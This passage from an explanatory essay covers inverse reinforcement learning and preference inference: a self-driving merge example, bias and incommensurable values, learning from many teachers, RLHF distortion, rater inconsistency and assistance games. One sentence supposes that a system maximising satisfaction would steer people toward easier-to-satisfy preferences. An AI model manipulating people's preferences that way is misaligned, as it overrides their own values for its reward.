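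Suppose A buys a car that decides when to merge, and its software uses the inferred cost and B's true rate of 40%. The software calculates that going is worth 0.25, so the car always goes. With the true cost, going is worth −0.50. A lost about 0.37 per meeting when driving unaided and now loses 0.50. The software predicted A perfectly but still made A worse off, because it corrected A's belief without correcting the reward it had inferred from that belief.

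A well-chosen new situation would have exposed the error. If someone tells A how often B really goes, A's rate falls from 73% to about 12%, while the observer still predicts 73%.

If Denmark adopted the car taxes that Rawat and Rust discuss, economists could check the predicted behaviour against what people bought. But the claim that most people would be better off also assumes that the inferred preferences measure welfare, and purchase records cannot confirm that even if the forecast is correct.

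The remaining option is to ask people whether they agree with the inferred reward. A collision cost of 0.88 implies that A would accept a collision in return for getting through first at one other meeting. Most drivers would reject that trade if asked, and the observer would learn that something in the model was wrong. None of the studies described so far asked people whether they stood by the reward inferred from their behavior. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) used a similar format, in which people taught a robot to carry a mug by answering ten questions per task about which movements they preferred. But the researchers had told them the goals, such as keeping the mug upright and away from a laptop, so the study tested whether the method could recover a known reward from human answers.

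### Who decides what counts as an error?

Researchers who model biases usually hope that the reward left after removing them approximates what the person values. For the loss-averse version of A, removing the extra weight on losses lowered the collision cost from 0.88 to 0.39. The objection is that A's behaviour does not show that this weight is a mistake, so, by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, calling it one requires a normative assumption.

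Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that a rational person needn't maximise expected utility, so failing to do so isn't automatically an error. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that IRL treats facts about how people behave as instructions for how an AI system should behave.

The best reply comes from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves, who recommend models of "resource rationality". These models assume that people make good use of limited time and computing power. Acting from habit, for example, saves planning when time is short. This assumption gives the observer a principled reason to expect some errors and not others, and to give more weight to choices that people made after longer thought. It also makes it implausible that A is competently pursuing collisions and always failing.

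The reply is convincing for false beliefs, because A would probably agree that the old estimate was a mistake after learning how often B really goes. It is weaker for loss aversion, which A might still endorse after careful thought. Resource rationality also makes a mild normative assumption that people are trying to do well by their own standards.

### Changing preferences and shared norms

A second objection is that there may be no fixed reward to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe preferences as something people construct from their reasons and values, often at the moment of choice, and revise as they learn, reflect or adapt to what is available. People can also change their preferences on purpose, for instance by practising an art to learn to appreciate it.

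Defenders of inferred rewards can answer that people's preferences often change because they are learning what they like. An observer could then aim for what people would want with more information, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* is a step towards this. But this answer doesn't cover people whose values really change, or who have come to accept oppressive conditions, because their later preferences aren't better informed than their earlier ones. A system that maximised satisfaction over time would also have an incentive to steer people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

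Norms raise a different problem, because A may give way to follow the rule at this junction and would do the opposite if the rule changed. A modeller can add a term for following the rule, just as the altruism weight w adds a term for B's reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept this as a partial solution, but the added term gives no way to judge whether the norm is a good one. If people in some town had learned always to give way to expensive cars, the inferred reward would include a preference for giving way to the rich.

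The deepest disagreement is over whether one number can represent several values. *The Specification Trap* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue that if some values are incommensurable (they can't be compared on a common scale), the utility function these methods are meant to infer doesn't exist. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of choosing between life in a democracy with a risk of severe poverty and a secure life without political freedom. Someone may think neither option is better, but also not think they are equally good.

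The logit rule can't represent this, because it treats a person who chooses each country half the time as valuing them equally. If one country offered an extra $100 a year, someone who valued them equally should start to favour it, but someone who can't compare them may remain just as torn. A feasible reward set doesn't solve the problem either, because its width represents the observer's uncertainty rather than what the person hasn't settled. Some alternatives keep a separate score for each value, which preserves the conflict but leaves the system without a rule for resolving it.

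Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a single reward reasonable in narrow settings such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people willingly trade one value against another. For a general assistant, they propose standards that suit its role and that the people affected would have to agree on. A good assistant would, for instance, help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. Inference remains useful because such an assistant still has to learn what its user wants, but it should treat the inferred reward as evidence and not try to maximise it.

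### Learning from like-minded people

A system that serves many people needs some way to combine what it learns about them. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, start from the friendliest case. Every teacher i has reward weights

wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ,

where w* is an underlying reward common to all and ηᵢ is random noise, drawn independently for each teacher from the same distribution. Each teacher then acts optimally for their own wᵢ. The teachers act alone, so this isn't a game between them.

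A standard IRL method applied to everyone's behaviour at once looks for a policy that matches the teachers' average on each feature, such as speed or safety. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, given enough teachers and long enough records, this policy does almost as well under w* as copying a randomly chosen teacher. They also prove an upper bound on how far the random teacher falls short of the best policy. That gap can grow in proportion to the number of features, and it needn't shrink with more teachers.

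In the worst case, no method can do better than the random teacher, even with unlimited data, because two underlying rewards with different best policies can produce exactly the same mix of behaviour.

Their experiments use a hard but solvable case. Suppose w* gives speed and safety a weight of 1 each. A balanced style of driving scores 1 on both, a fast style scores 2 on speed and −0.1 on safety, and a careful style scores the reverse. Balanced driving is worth 2 and the others 1.9. But a teacher prefers the balanced style only if their two weights are within 10% of each other. If the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of 1, only about 5 or 6% of teachers prefer it, and a vote would pick one of the worse styles. Noothigattu and colleagues instead search for the w* that would produce the observed share of teachers preferring each option. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method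 reliably found the best option in many cases where the most popular choice was wrong.

That success depends on treating disagreement as noise around a common reward. Noothigattu and colleagues defend this assumption with the philosopher John Rawls's comparison of moral judgement to grammar, whose rules people share but apply imperfectly. If some drivers really care more about speed than others, there is no w* to recover. They also warn that learning from a group whose values don't centre on a reasonable moral system may produce undesirable behaviour.

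The feasible-set method of Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness because it also assumes one true reward. Suppose one person always chooses X, another always chooses Y, and the observer assumes that each person's choice earns at most 0.1 less reward than the best option. Both limits hold only if the rewards for X and Y are within 0.1 of each other. The inferred reward would then imply that the choice hardly matters, even if both people care about it a great deal.

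### The logit rule inside language models

Many language models learn from comparisons through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to a prompt, a program fits a reward to their choices, and further training pushes the language model towards responses with a high reward. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ with probability

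1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))).

This is the logit rule for two options, with β set to 1. As in the merge example, one person's comparisons aren't enough to tell strong preferences from consistent choices.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, observe that fitting one such model to people who disagree produces the reward of a "mythical user". Suppose 60% of people value X more than Y by 0.5, and 40% value Y more than X by 1. Y is then better on average, by 0.1. But with β = 4, X wins about 54% of comparisons. The 40% already choose Y nearly every time, so their comparisons can't show the full strength of their preference. The fitted reward therefore ranks X first, and a model trained to maximise it would always produce X. With β = 1, X would win only 48% of comparisons, and the fitted reward would correctly rank Y first.

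Gölz and colleagues define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by what a method achieves, in the worst case. If each person gives one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 4 the lower bound on distortion is about 2.07, so no method can guarantee half of the best average utility. RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β when training also keeps the model close to its starting point, as is usual. Nash learning from human feedback looks for responses that hold up in comparisons against any rival instead of fitting a reward, and its distortion comes close to the lower bound. These results are worst cases, not estimates for existing products. They also assume that everyone's utilities are on one scale with the same β, an assumption the altruism weight also depended on.

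According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), the fitted reward ranks responses much as the Borda voting rule does, by the share of comparisons each one wins. The ranking can therefore change when the data contain many near-copies of one response. No single reward can reproduce a voting cycle, in which majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result that, under general preferences, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows.

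Pairwise comparisons may not even reveal what types of people are in a population. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that identifying the types requires rankings of at least three responses. Suppose half of one population ranks three responses XYZ and the other half ZYX, while half of a second population ranks them YXZ and the other half ZXY. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so these splits can't distinguish them, even though the natural compromise is Y in the first and X in the second.

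### Do raters have the preferences they report?

So far, we have assumed that each rater has a stable preference, whatever the others think. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that this assumption often fails for questions about values. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that some people give almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Others form a view on the spot, so describing the same outcome as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads them to different choices.

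Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two sets of ratings used in alignment research, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Random errors would mostly cancel out in a large average, so a shift this large suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in a particular direction.

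The result shows that the verdicts depend heavily on which raters researchers include, but not that the filtered verdicts are closer to what people value, since consistent raters may differ from the rest in their opinions as well as their care. Filtering for consistency also misses one of the problems that Ghafouri and colleagues describe. Two raters can both be perfectly consistent yet answer different questions, if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

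A single β for everyone can't account for errors of this kind, because they aren't random. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes checking whether changes in a rater's state while they work are another source of such errors. If many raters drift the same way under the same conditions, collecting more labels under those conditions won't remove the error.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that raters usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as harmlessness, not whether they would like to receive it. A reward fitted to those judgements is closer to a norm for assistants than to anyone's personal values.

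### Systems that know they might be wrong

RLHF normally fits the reward first and maximises it afterwards. An assistance game, also called cooperative IRL, combines the two steps. *AssistanceZero* (2025) defines it as a Markov game in which a person and an assistant share one reward function. Only the person knows this function, so the assistant must learn it from the person's actions while it helps them.

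The uncertainty is useful because the car can use it to decide when to defer to A. Suppose A's car has inferred only that the collision cost lies between 0.27 and 1.33. Against B, going is worth between 0.07 and 0.49, so the car can go without asking. Against drivers who go 60% of the time, going is worth between −0.40 and 0.24, so the car should leave the decision to A. *The Specification Trap* credits assistance games with this kind of deference. But it only helps if the range contains the true cost. If the true cost were 2.76, the car would still go against B without asking, which would be the wrong choice.

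Because the person knows that the assistant is watching, they may also choose actions that teach it. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration*, model a person who does this imperfectly. The person follows the logit rule, and the value of each action includes its effect on what the robot will believe. Earlier methods assumed that the person could see the robot's beliefs. Here the person has to estimate them:

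1. The robot acts, and the person then responds.
2. The robot updates its belief about the person's reward by Bayes' rule.
3. The person keeps 100 guesses about what the robot believes and updates each one in the light of the latest actions.
4. The person gives more weight to guesses that would explain the robot's action, then draws a new set of 100 accordingly.

Li and colleagues tested the method in a cooking task and a grid task, with simulated people who followed the logit rule. The method learned the person's reward better than three earlier methods. In the cooking task, they also varied β, which sets how rational the person is. At β = 0.5 the robot never settled on a belief. At 1, 5 and 10, the person's estimate of the robot's belief became accurate after about 260, 140 and 80 steps. But the robot ended up less sure of the person's true reward at β = 10 than at β = 5. Li and colleagues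 suggest that highly rational people are worse at choosing actions that teach the robot.

The failure at β = 0.5 is harder to explain by noise alone. If the right ingredient is worth 1 more than the wrong one, a person with β = 0.5 still picks it 62% of the time, and a robot that knows β should work out the recipe within a few dozen choices. Some of the failure may arise because the method simplifies the problem by having the robot assume that the person already knows the robot's beliefs. People whose errors don't follow the logit rule would be a harder test.

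Computation is another limit. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant who interact over T rounds. The pair earns at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best joint policies would have earned, minus an amount that grows roughly as T^(3/4). Per round, that subtracted amount shrinks roughly as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. The paper also proves that guaranteeing a larger share is computationally intractable in general.

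Special cases can be easier to solve. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) cuts off reasoning after a few steps, as level-k models do, and finds exact solutions for games in which one round is enough to settle the robot's uncertainty. *AssistanceZero* instead tackles a larger problem, a building game like Minecraft with about 10^400 possible goals, whereas earlier work had around ten reward parameters or fewer.

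The logit rule already shapes widely used language models through RLHF, but in a form that treats each rater as judging alone. The Google Maps route model likewise treats other drivers as traffic. The multi-agent studies described above use only simulations, recordings and laboratory games, and none documents a deployed product that uses multi-agent IRL to learn people's values.
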